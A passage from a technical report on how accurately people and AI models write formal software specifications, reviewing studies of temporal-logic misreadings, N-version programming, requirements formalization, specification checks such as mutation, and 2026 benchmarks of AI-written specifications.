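Participants had only brief training, no tools and no previous experience of the game. Engineers who have worked on one system for years would probably do better, but few people have checked how much better. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. They also cite an experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students on a specification course read an older notation called Z. The students interpreted 89% of symbols correctly, but only 63% of incomplete operations.

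### Misreading "always" and "until"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of states without giving exact times. Its main operators are $G(x)$, which means that $x$ is always true; $F(x)$, that $x$ is true at least once; $X(x)$, that $x$ is true in the next state; and $x \; U \; y$, that $y$ eventually becomes true and $x$ is true until then.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, first collected likely mistakes from 90 students, then tested three more groups. The questions were short and concerned simple things, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

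| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

All the researchers had used LTL before, and most worked in formal methods. They did better than the students but still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". One question asked for a formula meaning that each time the red light is lit, it must go dark in the next state and light up again one state later:

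$$G\big(Red \Rightarrow (X(\neg Red) \wedge X(X(Red)))\big)$$

Without the $G$, the formula applies only to the first state. If the red light is off in that state, the lights can do anything and still satisfy the formula.

A subtler mistake caught researchers as well as students. Asked to require that the red light be on in exactly one state, some wrote:

$$F\big(Red \wedge X(G(\neg Red))\big)$$

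This formula requires a last state with the light on, but it allows the light to go on and off many times before that. People who write such formulas seem to have read "eventually" as "the first time". The formula $\neg Red \; U \; (Red \wedge X(G(\neg Red)))$ is correct because it also requires the light to be off beforehand. Both mistakes produce weak specifications, which correct software would also satisfy.

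Some of the mismatches arose because the English was ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is lit now or later, or that it must change from off to on. Eighteen answers from the 2021 students were correct for a reading that Greenman and colleagues hadn't intended.

Notation mattered in one case in this study. The students' software used the word "after" for $X$, and some students wrote it between two clauses, as in English. The software accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. The next year's course called the operator "next_state", and Greenman and colleagues' data suggest that this helped. Changing a word can evidently prevent a particular mistake, even though translating whole formulas into English didn't help Siu's participants.

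Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the part of this study in which people judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in their own experiment, but people again had more trouble when the right answer was "no".

More recent work has mostly asked people for opinions. For *SpecSyn* (2026), which presents a tool that generates specifications, 17 graduate students rated how well specifications captured what a program was meant to do. The students agreed closely about the tool's output, which *SpecSyn* treats as a sign of accuracy. But agreement can also come from a shared bias, such as the bias towards "valid" among Siu's participants.

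*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a better design, in which readers answer comprehension questions about five pairs of specifications, each pair written in two notations. One control specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause, to identify readers who answer from memory. The experiment was still a plan in November 2026.

### Many programs from one specification

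A second reader of a specification might catch the first reader's misunderstanding, but is less likely to if the two tend to make the same mistakes. The best evidence on whether they do comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the programs vote on each answer.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs developed independently would also fail independently, which was the hope behind multi-version programming. In their experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same six-page specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on one million simulated inputs.

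If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both should fail on about one input in a million. The test extends this to any number of programs. Suppose program $i$ fails on a fraction $p_i$ of the inputs. Under independence, the chances that no program fails, that exactly one fails, and that at least two fail on a given input are:

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j), \qquad P_m = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

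With $T$ inputs, at least two programs should fail together on about $T P_m$ of them. If they actually do so on $K$ inputs, the gap in standard deviations is:

$$z = \frac{K - T P_m}{\sqrt{T P_m (1-P_m)}}$$

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the programs in the 1986 data produced 1,255 shared failures, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and anything above 2.58 rejects independence at the 99% level.

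Advocates of N-version programming replied that the students had worked carelessly. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that six of the 27 programs never failed, and that a NASA-led group with 20 programs from four universities also had to reject independence. They add that they had concluded only that independence did not hold for this particular problem.

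Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. The systems attempted 69 versions in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Changing the language or the AI system did not eliminate the shared failures.

| Per million inputs | Students (1986) | AI systems (2026) |
|---|---:|---:|
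| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, predicted by independence | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, at most, under independence | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is calculated from the average failure rate $p$. A vote among three programs goes wrong if at least two fail, and there are three possible pairs, so if the programs failed independently, the vote would go wrong at an average rate of at most $3p^2$. Voting helped a good deal in both experiments, but far less than it would have with independent failures. A single program that failed on 10,469 inputs accounts for more than half of the AI average of 387.

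Most of the AI programs' shared failures came from a geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (1, 0), a circle of radius 1 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

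In their introduction, Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their detailed analysis doesn't support this, since the question about the circle is clear and the programs got it wrong. They did find one real ambiguity, which caused a smaller group of failures. The specification allowed two ways of comparing an angle with a limit. Both give the same result in exact arithmetic, but not under the specification's rule for treating nearly equal numbers as equal.

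The students' failures had similar origins. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Other programmers had made apparently different errors that still caused failures on the same inputs. Three points almost in a line, for instance, might make one program miscalculate an angle and another miscalculate a circle.

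These experiments measured how often people misread or badly implemented a specification that everyone treated as right, not how often specifications are wrong. The experimenters counted a failure when a program disagreed with a reference program written to the same specification. If the specification had required a launch in the wrong circumstances, every program that implemented it correctly would have agreed with the reference, and the experimenters would have recorded no failure.

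Two people who formalize the same difficult requirement may well make mistakes at the same point, which affects how much to trust a second opinion.

Disagreement between versions is more informative than agreement because it can lead engineers to an ambiguous passage, though the ambiguity can still be hard to spot. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, seven of which were similar across several programs. Only two of those seven were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

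### Turning English requirements into formulas

Writing a specification exposes problems in the English requirements behind it, while reading a finished one is a weak check. Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues reported three NASA case studies of this in *Experiences Using Lightweight Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling* (1998). The teams formally modeled selected requirements for spacecraft fault protection, the software that detects and responds to failures. They did this while the projects were still revising the requirements, and passed on the problems they found.

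In related work on the Cassini spacecraft, Lutz and Yoko Ampo listed 37 issues:

| Issue | Number |
|---|---:|
| Undocumented assumptions | 11 |
| Inadequate requirements for abnormal or boundary cases | 10 |
| Inconsistencies and problems tracing requirements between documents | 9 |
| Imprecise terms | 6 |
| Logical errors | 1 |

Someone trying to write the formula is likely to find most of these problems before any proof begins. The 11 undocumented assumptions belong in $K$, and a proof of the finished software would have depended on them whether or not anyone had written them down.

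Engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins relied more on automatic analysis. For *Proving the Shalls* (2006), Miller, Tribble, Whalen and Heimdahl built a formal model of an aircraft's flight guidance system. They translated several hundred English requirements, each stating what the system "shall" do, into properties the model should satisfy. They checked these properties with a theorem prover and a model checker, which explores every state the model can reach and reports any sequence of events that violates a property. When a property failed, the engineers had to decide whether the model or the requirement was wrong, and they found many errors in both.

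A later Rockwell Collins project checked nearly 600 properties of software that routes information to cockpit displays. The engineers found 98 errors in early versions of the design. This is good evidence that formalized requirements expose design mistakes early, but much weaker evidence about mistakes in the requirements themselves.

A count of the errors found doesn't show how many remain, but searching the same specifications by two methods and comparing the results can give some idea. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer working without AI models read 300 programming problems written in Lean, each with a description and a formal specification. Separately, the project tried to prove theorems about the problems. The review and the proofs together exposed specification errors in 14 problems, but both methods caught the error in only three. Either method alone would therefore probably have missed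 some of these errors, and both may have missed others.

### Running the specification on examples

The sorting specification from the beginning of the report is small enough for trying out four checks that don't rely on reading alone. Its first version required only that the output be in order.

The simplest check is to pick an input, write down the right answer by hand, and see whether the specification accepts it. For [3, 1, 3] the right answer is [1, 3, 3], which is in order, so the specification accepts it. This check can expose an over-strong specification, such as one that requires each item to be strictly larger than the one before, but not a weak one, which accepts right answers as well as some wrong ones.

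The engineer must also try wrong answers to find a weakness. The specification accepts [] and [0, 0, 0] for the same input, and either one reveals the problem. Siu's results suggest that people won't try wrong answers unprompted, so a project should require them in the test set.

A verification tool can make right answers more useful by checking whether the specification guarantees them. In the language Dafny, code that calls a routine may rely only on what the routine's specification guarantees. Suppose a test calls the sorting routine on [3, 1, 3] and asserts that the result is [1, 3, 3]. Dafny can't prove the assertion from the weak specification, even if the routine sorts correctly.

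*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used assertions of this kind in a trial with seven master's students. Each wrote the missing specifications and proof annotations for six Dafny tasks, with an AI tool for some and by hand for the rest. The tool clearly improved their success rates and times. The assertions would pass only with a correct specification, so success required more than a completed proof, but they checked only the cases included in the tests.

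### Proving expected consequences

Examples cover single inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. The engineer lists facts that should follow from the specification and tries to prove each one:

1. The output has the same length as the input. The proof fails for "in order", with [] as a counterexample, so the engineer adds this condition.
2. Every value in the input appears in the output, and no others do. The proof fails again, with [0, 0, 0] as a counterexample, and the engineer adds this condition too.
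3. Each value appears as many times in the output as in the input. The proof fails on [1, 1, 3]. Replacing the added conditions with "the output is a permutation of the input" makes all three proofs succeed.

As in the factoring example, the engineer has to think of each fact first. It takes less foresight to ask whether two different outputs can both satisfy the specification for the same input. They can if the specification only requires the output to be in order, but, at least for lists of plain numbers, they can't once it also requires the output to be a permutation of the input.

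A specification that allows only one answer can still be wrong, as "the output is empty" would be for a sorting program. Allowing more than one is not always an error. If the list contains customer records sorted by surname, two customers called Smith may appear in either order, and somebody has to decide whether that matters.

### Testing whether the assumptions can all be true

Suppose the sorting routine is meant for short lists of switch settings, and its specification assumes that the input has at least three items, that every item is 0 or 1, and that no item appears twice. No list satisfies all three assumptions, though each looks harmless on its own, so any proof would be vacuous.

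To check for this, the engineer leaves out the program and uses a solver to look for an input that meets every assumption. If none exists, the proof is worthless. The engineer can then check whether every permitted input has at least one acceptable output. For example, if the specification requires the output to be a strictly increasing permutation of the input, [3, 1, 3] has no acceptable output, so no program can meet the specification.

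Finding one input is a weak test, however. If the only assumption is that no item appears twice, the solver returns something like [1, 2, 3] and the check succeeds, but the proof doesn't cover [3, 1, 3], which users may need to sort. Trying inputs from real use is more informative, as is confirming that the tool can reach every check in the proof, which is how the audit of Amazon's library came across a faulty definition of a valid buffer.

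Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass a vacuity check and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. For example, the formula that let the red light go on and off repeatedly is satisfiable and rules out some behavior.

### Breaking the program on purpose

The last check, called mutation, starts with a correct program and its proof. The engineer introduces a fault and runs the verification again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak to exclude that fault. The table shows four faulty versions of a sorting program and whether each specification excludes them:

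| Fault | Output for [3, 1, 3] | In order | In order, same length | In order, same length, same set of values | In order, permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts from largest to smallest | [3, 3, 1] | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Removes duplicates | [1, 3] | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Overwrites every item with the smallest | [1, 1, 1] | no | no | yes | yes |
| Removes duplicates, then fills the gaps with the smallest | [1, 1, 3] | no | no | no | yes |

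IronFleet's auditors tried a mutation by hand when they turned off its check for repeated requests and found that the proof still succeeded. Unlike the search for expected consequences, mutation doesn't require the engineer to guess which property is missing. A tool can make hundreds of small changes, such as swapping "less than" for "greater than" or deleting a line, and report the ones for which the proof still succeeds.

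An engineer then has to examine the survivors, because not every change is a fault. Replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" in a comparison often leaves the output of a sorting program unchanged, and the proof should succeed. A proof can also fail when the output still meets the specification, because most proofs depend on hints about how the code works, and a change to the code can make a hint false. To confirm that the specification excludes the fault, the engineer should look for an output of the changed program that violates the specification.

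Small automatic changes also tend to produce crude faults. A single edit could easily reverse the order of a sort, but it is unlikely to produce the program in the last row of the table, which removes duplicates and then hides the loss. A specification that requires the right order, length and set of values could therefore reject many automatically mutated programs and still accept [1, 1, 3].

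## Tests of specifications written by AI

A language model can draft a formal specification in seconds, and in 2026 several research groups measured how often such drafts are correct. Most groups tested the drafts on correct and incorrect answers, as an engineer can do by hand, but for hundreds of tasks.

### Accepting right programs and rejecting wrong ones

A good specification accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one, so its score has two parts:

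$$\text{acceptance} = \frac{\text{correct programs accepted}}{\text{correct programs tried}} \qquad \text{rejection} = \frac{\text{wrong programs rejected}}{\text{wrong programs tried}}$$

In practice, researchers usually run the programs on some inputs and count outputs instead of programs.

*Beyond Type-checking* tries these measures on a tiny requirement: given a whole number $x$, return any larger whole number $y$. Two correct programs return $x+1$ and $x+2$, and two wrong ones return $x$ and $x-1$. The inputs −1, 0 and 1 must all work.

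| Specification | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Required inputs allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $y > x$ | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| $y \ge x$ | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| $y = x + 1$ | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| $y > x$, assuming $x > 0$ | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| $y > x$, assuming something false | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The specification $y \ge x$ is weak because it accepts a program that returns its input unchanged, which the requirement forbids. The specification $y = x+1$ is over-strong because it rejects a program that returns $x+2$, which the requirement allows. However, it accepts no incorrect programs, since any program that returns $x+1$ meets the requirement.

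The last two rows have perfect scores in the first two columns because those columns test only the condition on outputs. Assumptions about inputs need a third measure, the share of required inputs that they allow. If that share is zero, as in the last row, any proof is vacuous.

The share of wrong programs that a specification rejects also depends on which ones the researchers try. If they had tried only the one that returns $x-1$, the weak specification $y \ge x$ would have scored 100%.

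### Opposite meanings of "complete"

Papers on this subject often call specifications "sound" or "complete", but they don't agree on what the words mean. In the usage that *Beyond Type-checking* takes from VERINA, one of the main benchmarks, a condition on outputs is sound if it rejects wrong outputs and complete if it accepts right ones. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, instead use "completeness" for the share of faulty programs that a specification rejects. They call the other share "correctness". A writer who pairs their meaning of "complete" with "sound" has to reverse "sound" as well:

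| Label | In VERINA's usage | In the reverse usage |
|---|---|---|
| Not sound | Weak | Over-strong |
| Not complete | Over-strong | Weak |

Weakness was the bigger problem for the small models that Le-Anh and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open-weight model, wrote conditions on final outputs that scored 77% for acceptance but only 24% for rejection. After the researchers trained it on assertions they had already tested against deliberately broken programs, the scores rose to 90% and 46%.

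### Scores on CLEVER

VERINA and CLEVER, both from 2025, are the usual starting benchmarks for AI-written specifications. In each, a model receives a short English description of a function and must write a specification, the code and a proof in Lean.

CLEVER has 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval, a 2021 set of short Python exercises. A specification counts as correct only if the model can prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. In the original experiments, the best method did this for three tasks, and the best end-to-end result was one task.

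Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each worked as an agent that could edit files, run Lean and search its library. The best end-to-end result rose from one task to 59.

Errors in the reference specifications lowered that score. The agents produced arguments that 80 of the 161 specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. Earlier automatic testing had flagged only 18 tasks as defective.

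*Beyond Type-checking* gives an example of a faulty reference, for the area of a triangle with base $a$ and height $h$. The reference was supposed to cover the cases $a = 0$ and $a \ne 0$ separately, but a misplaced bracket put both under the condition $a = 0$:

$$a = 0 \Rightarrow \big(result = 0 \,\wedge\, (a \neq 0 \Rightarrow 2 \cdot result / a = h)\big)$$

The faulty reference specification allows any answer if the base isn't zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts 999 as well as the correct area, 3. The newer model GPT-5.6 wrote a correct specification for this task, $a \times h / 2$ when $a$ and $h$ aren't negative. CLEVER's scoring would count this as a failure because a correct specification can't be equivalent to the faulty reference.

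Claude's first run shows how much the final score conceals:

| Result of comparing Claude's specification with the reference | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| Claude proved them equivalent | 59 |
| Claude argued that the reference was wrong | 66 |
| Both were defensible readings of the English | 22 |
| Claude argued that its own specification was wrong | 9 |
| Claude argued that both were wrong | 1 |
| Claude ran out of time | 4 |

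Counting the first three rows as successes gives 147 of 161, or 91%. But Claude judged its own specifications in this comparison. Sosso and colleagues looked through its work for obvious errors, and the CLEVER team confirmed only the verdicts on the benchmark.

The 80 tasks with sound references provide better evidence. In the first run, Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference in 58 of them (73%) and judged 70 (88%) valid, so its true success rate was probably between those two figures.

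The scoring can also pass a model wrongly. If the reference and generated specifications are both impossible for any program to satisfy, they are equivalent, and the model passes with a useless specification.

### Scores on VERINA

VERINA tests specifications on examples, which avoids the need for an equivalence proof. A specification passes a task only if it handles every example correctly. The 189 tasks average about six right outputs and 13 wrong ones each, few enough that many weak specifications could pass.

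Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, looked for wrong outputs that were better at exposing flawed specifications. They collected specifications from several models and had a stronger model write programs to exploit the gaps in them. When a specification accepted an output that differed from the reference program's, they added that output to the tests. This raised the average number of wrong outputs per task from 13 to 1,114. They also added many correct outputs and invalid inputs. The whole expansion cost $58.89 in model fees.

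GPT-5.5's score for specifications fell from 68.8% to 44.4%, a difference of 46 tasks. Its score for writing code fell much less, from 96.8% to 86.2%. Some of the 46 specifications may have been too strong rather than too weak, rejecting the extra correct outputs. The method also counts any output that differs from the reference program's as wrong, which could penalize good specifications for tasks with several right answers.

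*VeriContest* (2026), which uses competitive-programming problems, shows a similar gap. On its smaller test set, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97% of the problems and passing specifications for 57%. It produced the specification, code and proof together for 6%.

Crocker expected specifications to contain fewer errors than programs. The opposite seems true for GPT-5.5, at least on tasks like these. Some of the difference is probably because models are trained on far more ordinary code than formal specifications. The tests also differ, since code has to produce one right answer per input, while a specification has to exclude every wrong answer tested. Still, if a model's specifications are wrong more often than its code, a failed proof is at least as likely to result from a bad specification as from a bad program.

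### Failures that a proof exposes

A benchmark score lumps together three very different failures:

| Failure | Example | What happens to the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The specification doesn't compile | It mixes two incompatible types of number | It can't begin |
| It gives the proof tool too little to work with | It says that an array has ten elements, when the proof needs ten zeros | It fails |
| It states the wrong thing | It allows any area for a triangle | It can succeed |

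The first two waste time, but nobody relies on a proof because of them. Only the third can remain after a proof succeeds, and it makes up an unknown and perhaps small part of many reported failure rates.

In August 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, reported low scores for six models on HumanEval's 164 tasks. The models wrote specifications in Rocq, and each specification had to pass three stages:

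1. It compiles.
2. A model can prove that it accepts every right answer in the tests, of which there are about 756 per task.
3. A model can't prove that it accepts any of ten wrong answers.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, passing all three stages on 46 tasks (28%). GPT-5 passed on 25 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on two. 36 of Gemini's specifications and 151 of DeepSeek's failed to compile. Yang and colleagues classified 156 compilation errors that the three best models made, and the most common (45%) was confusing one type with another, such as natural numbers with integers.

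The second stage measures skill at proving as much as the quality of the specification. People with years of experience in theorem proving wrote and cross-checked a specification for each task, and only 50 of these (30%) passed the same tests. Most of the others presumably failed because the model couldn't find the proofs. A score of 28% is close to what careful human work achieved.

No specification that passed the second stage failed the third. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specifications were precise, but a weak specification could easily have passed the third stage too. If the model judged that a specification rejected a wrong answer, no proof was required. If the model tried and failed to prove that the specification accepted the answer, that also counted as a rejection.

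*Beyond Type-checking* (October 2026) found even more problems with the scoring. It tested GPT-5.6 in four set-ups that differed in their prompts and in how they repaired errors. On VERINA, 85% to 96% of attempts compiled, depending on the set-up. Of 756 attempts, 185 passed the behavioral tests, 469 didn't and 102 had no usable result. But 357 of the 469 involved errors in the testing software, and there wasn't enough evidence to confirm that the specification was wrong in the other 112. One set-up scored zero although 173 of its 189 specifications compiled. These results are very weak evidence of how often GPT-5.6 misstates a requirement.

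Measures of textual similarity don't solve the problem. GPT-5.6's specification for integer square roots was provably equivalent to the reference but scored only 0.435 out of 1 for structural similarity. Other specifications scored 1 because the tool compared only fragments, such as the type of the input with the type of the output.

### The VeriFast study

VeriFast verifies programs in C and other languages, and is particularly suited to programs that handle linked data in memory. It needs a contract, which states what a function requires and guarantees, and many annotations that guide the proof. Adding an item to the end of a linked list takes 16 lines of code and 34 lines of these annotations.

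A mistake in the annotations can make a proof fail but can't change the contract's meaning, whereas a mistake in the contract can change what the proof shows. Most benchmarks don't separate these two kinds of mistake, but Fan, Tran and colleagues did so for 303 C functions in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (June 2026). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each function with its intended behavior described in English, as a formal contract, or as a fuller contract with extra details for the proof.

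Only 31% of the 2,727 results verified. The rate was 25% when the models started from English and 40% when they started from the fuller contract. In a sample of failed attempts, Fan and colleagues attributed 94% of the errors to poor knowledge of the verifier, such as its syntax and memory rules, rather than to faulty logic in general.

The contracts were much better. In 87% of the results the contract meant the same as the original, in 5% it was stronger, and in 4% it was weaker. The rest had changed in other ways, often because parts were missing or duplicated. Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from English descriptions, where they made up 13% of the results. The models also changed what the code did in 9% of cases, so a user has to check that the verified program still does what the supplied one did.

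Even people had trouble deciding whether a contract matched its English description. At least two researchers judged each contract independently, and they disagreed more than 275 times on the 909 results that started from English. They attributed the disagreements to ambiguity in the descriptions.

### Specifications that fit the fault

Suppose a program should sort a list but also removes duplicates by mistake. A model given both the requirement and the program might specify that the output is strictly increasing and has the same set of values as the input. The proof would then succeed, because the specification wrongly requires the program to remove duplicates.

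Wang, Chen and colleagues tested for this in October 2026 (*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*). They took 500 correct C programs and 903 faulty ones, all originally written by people, from 500 programming-contest problems. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each requirement with a program, without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote specifications in ACSL, a notation for C, and the researchers used the verification tool Frama-C to try to prove that each program met its specification.

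For a faulty program, a good specification should make the proof fail. The table shows how often the proof succeeded:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct programs proved (of 500) | 126 | 73 | 78 |
| Faulty programs proved (of 903) | 33 | 83 | 69 |
| Specification fitted the fault | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Specification was merely weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |

Across the three models, 111 of the 185 false assurances (60%) came from specifications that fitted the fault, and the rest came from weak ones. This split is less reliable than the total. The automatic labels came from running only the faulty program, and both kinds of specification accept what that program does, so they are hard to tell apart. But when people examined 150 of the specifications by hand, they also found more that fitted the fault (48) than weak ones (27).

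GPT-5.5 gave a false assurance for only 4% of the faulty programs, which sounds reassuring. But it also proved only 25% of the correct ones, so false assurances make up a larger share of its successful proofs. If a fraction $q$ of all programs are faulty, and proofs succeed for a fraction $f$ of faulty programs and $c$ of correct ones, the chance that a proved program is faulty is:

$$\frac{q f}{q f + (1-q)\,c}$$

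If half of the programs are faulty, this comes to 13% for GPT-5.5, 33% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 39% for GPT-5.4-mini. If only a tenth are faulty, GPT-5.5's figure falls to about 2%. The proof is therefore evidence that the program is right, but it provides far less certainty than people associate with the word "proof".

Such a proof may even be weaker evidence than the model's informal opinion. On 200 of the problems, Wang and colleagues also had the models reason in English about what each program does at each step and then judge whether it met the requirement. GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. If half of the programs were faulty, about 7% of those it approved would be faulty, compared with 13% of those it proved. The informal method used over four times as much text, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

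A failed proof did not guarantee a good specification either. Of the 727 specifications GPT-5.5 wrote for faulty programs that compiled, 694 led to failed proofs, but Wang and colleagues could confirm that only 235 of them described the requirement correctly. This is probably an undercount, because their automatic method left 303 unclassified, and people who checked a sample by hand judged more of it correct than the method did.

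### Why the code is tempting to copy

Developers might still give a model the code because, in the same study, specifications led to proofs more often when the models saw it. For correct programs, the three models' specifications led to a proof in 23% of cases when the models saw only the code, 18% when they also saw the requirement, and 9% when they saw the requirement with only the function's name and types.

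In one problem, the program must compute the number of cells in a diamond that grows by a layer at each step. The correct program uses the formula $2n(n-1)+1$. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate. Given the requirement as well, it described the diamond layer by layer, as the problem does. This specification is closer to what the problem's author asked for, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the layers add up to the number the formula gives.

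The method with the most successful proofs thus provides the least evidence about the requirement. It also strengthens De Millo and colleagues' worry about independence.

Having the model work out what the requirement demands before it sees the code barely helped in Wang and colleagues' tests. The number of faulty programs with a correct specification rose from 676 to 680 across the three models. Adding rounds of repair, in which the model revised its specification after seeing Frama-C's result, raised the number to 799. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with repair than without it (251 instead of 256). If the program is wrong, an error message from the prover can lead the model to change a correct specification.

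### Repairing one requirement at a time

Repair works better when the feedback comes from the requirement. In April 2026, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, described a method that links each part of a specification to a statement in the English description:

1. A model splits the description into small requirements. For "find the most frequent element", these might be that the list isn't empty, that no element occurs more often than the answer, and that a given rule settles ties.
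2. It writes tests for each requirement, including wrong answers, and records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. It writes a specification, if possible with a separate clause for each requirement.
4. Lean checks the specification against the tests. If automatic proof can't settle a test, a model judges it.
5. If the specification accepts 2 as the answer for [1, 2] when the tie rule requires 1, the record points to the tie rule, and the model repairs that clause.
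6. Once all the tests pass, a model tries to invent new ones that break the specification.

On VERINA, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%. The open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B improved from 36.7% to 68.5%, but a much smaller Qwen model gained only seven points.

Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Opus 4.5 scored 72.2% when it only reviewed and revised its own work, 73.8% with tests but no split into requirements, and 81.0% with the full method minus the final search for breaking tests. The weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 29.3% to 27.0% with self-review, and to 20.9% with tests but no split. A model that can't tell which clause caused a failure may damage a correct one.

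The score of 86.6% comes from VERINA's original tests, which Bai and colleagues showed to be lenient by using harder ones. The method also shares a weakness with N-version programming. It gets the expected answer for each test by running a program that a language model wrote from the same description, so if that program and the specification contain the same misunderstanding, the tests will not detect it.

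### Short functions and clear intent

The newest model in the VeriFast study was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newest in the August study were from late 2025. The other studies tested models up to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. None included the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. These would probably make fewer syntax errors and find more proofs, as newer models did on CLEVER. Wang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores.

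Newer models may not improve at stating requirements correctly as much as they improve at writing specifications that compile. GPT-5.5 wrote specifications that compiled for 81% of the faulty programs, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the share of faulty programs with a confirmed correct specification was almost the same, at 26% and 25%. GPT-5.5 did give fewer than half as many false assurances, which matters more for safety.

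The tasks are also much easier to understand than most real requirements. HumanEval's exercises describe a single function, often with examples. Contest problems are longer but have to be precise, because an automatic judge marks thousands of entries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such problems are more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements. Their programs average 33 lines, but even at this scale difficulty rises quickly as the code becomes more complex. When GPT-5.5 was given both the requirement and the code, its specifications led to proofs for 65% of correct programs without branches or loops, but only 3% of those with nested loops.

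Even these one-paragraph exercises can be read in more than one way. Claude tried to list every reasonable reading of the CLEVER tasks that it hadn't yet passed with a more detailed prompt, and produced 290 specifications for 105 tasks. Only 15 of them, covering 11 tasks, were provably equivalent to the reference. The other 275 weren't necessarily wrong, because many of the references contained errors. Somebody who knows the intent has to choose among the readings, and a longer requirements document will probably need many more such choices.

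The Mars Polar Lander's ambiguous rule about "use" of the sensor data would make a hard benchmark task. A benchmark's answer key would determine what "use" meant, but the lander's engineers had no answer key.

Benchmark tasks also lack assumptions about the physical world. A sorting function doesn't depend on shock absorbers or brakes, so a model can get full marks without checking whether a sensor reading means what the description implies. Of the five places where an error can survive, these studies test only (b), whether the specification captures a written requirement. They don't test whether a model would detect a missing requirement or a false assumption about the equipment, the errors that did so much harm in the accident records.

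## Relying on a guarantee when AI also drafts the specification

Those benchmarks had reference answers that the models couldn't see, but a developer who asks an AI agent for verified software seldom has any. The agent may write the specification, the code, the tests and the proof in one session, and the developer may read none of them. The proof's value then depends on how likely the agent is to have misread the request and on whether anything in the process would expose the misreading.

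### What people expect from cheap proofs

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them, since proving seL4 correct took about half a person-day per line of code. AI makes proofs cheaper and also more desirable, because Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Language models suit the work because the checker rejects invalid proofs, so a made-up step only wastes time. Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to the specification. He thought AI could help there too, by translating between English and formal notation, and called the danger of losing subtleties in translation "a manageable risk".

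His forecast about cost is holding up well. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving one property of its design by hand. It now thinks AI agents could probably do more than 95% of that proof and cut the time to less than one person-week.

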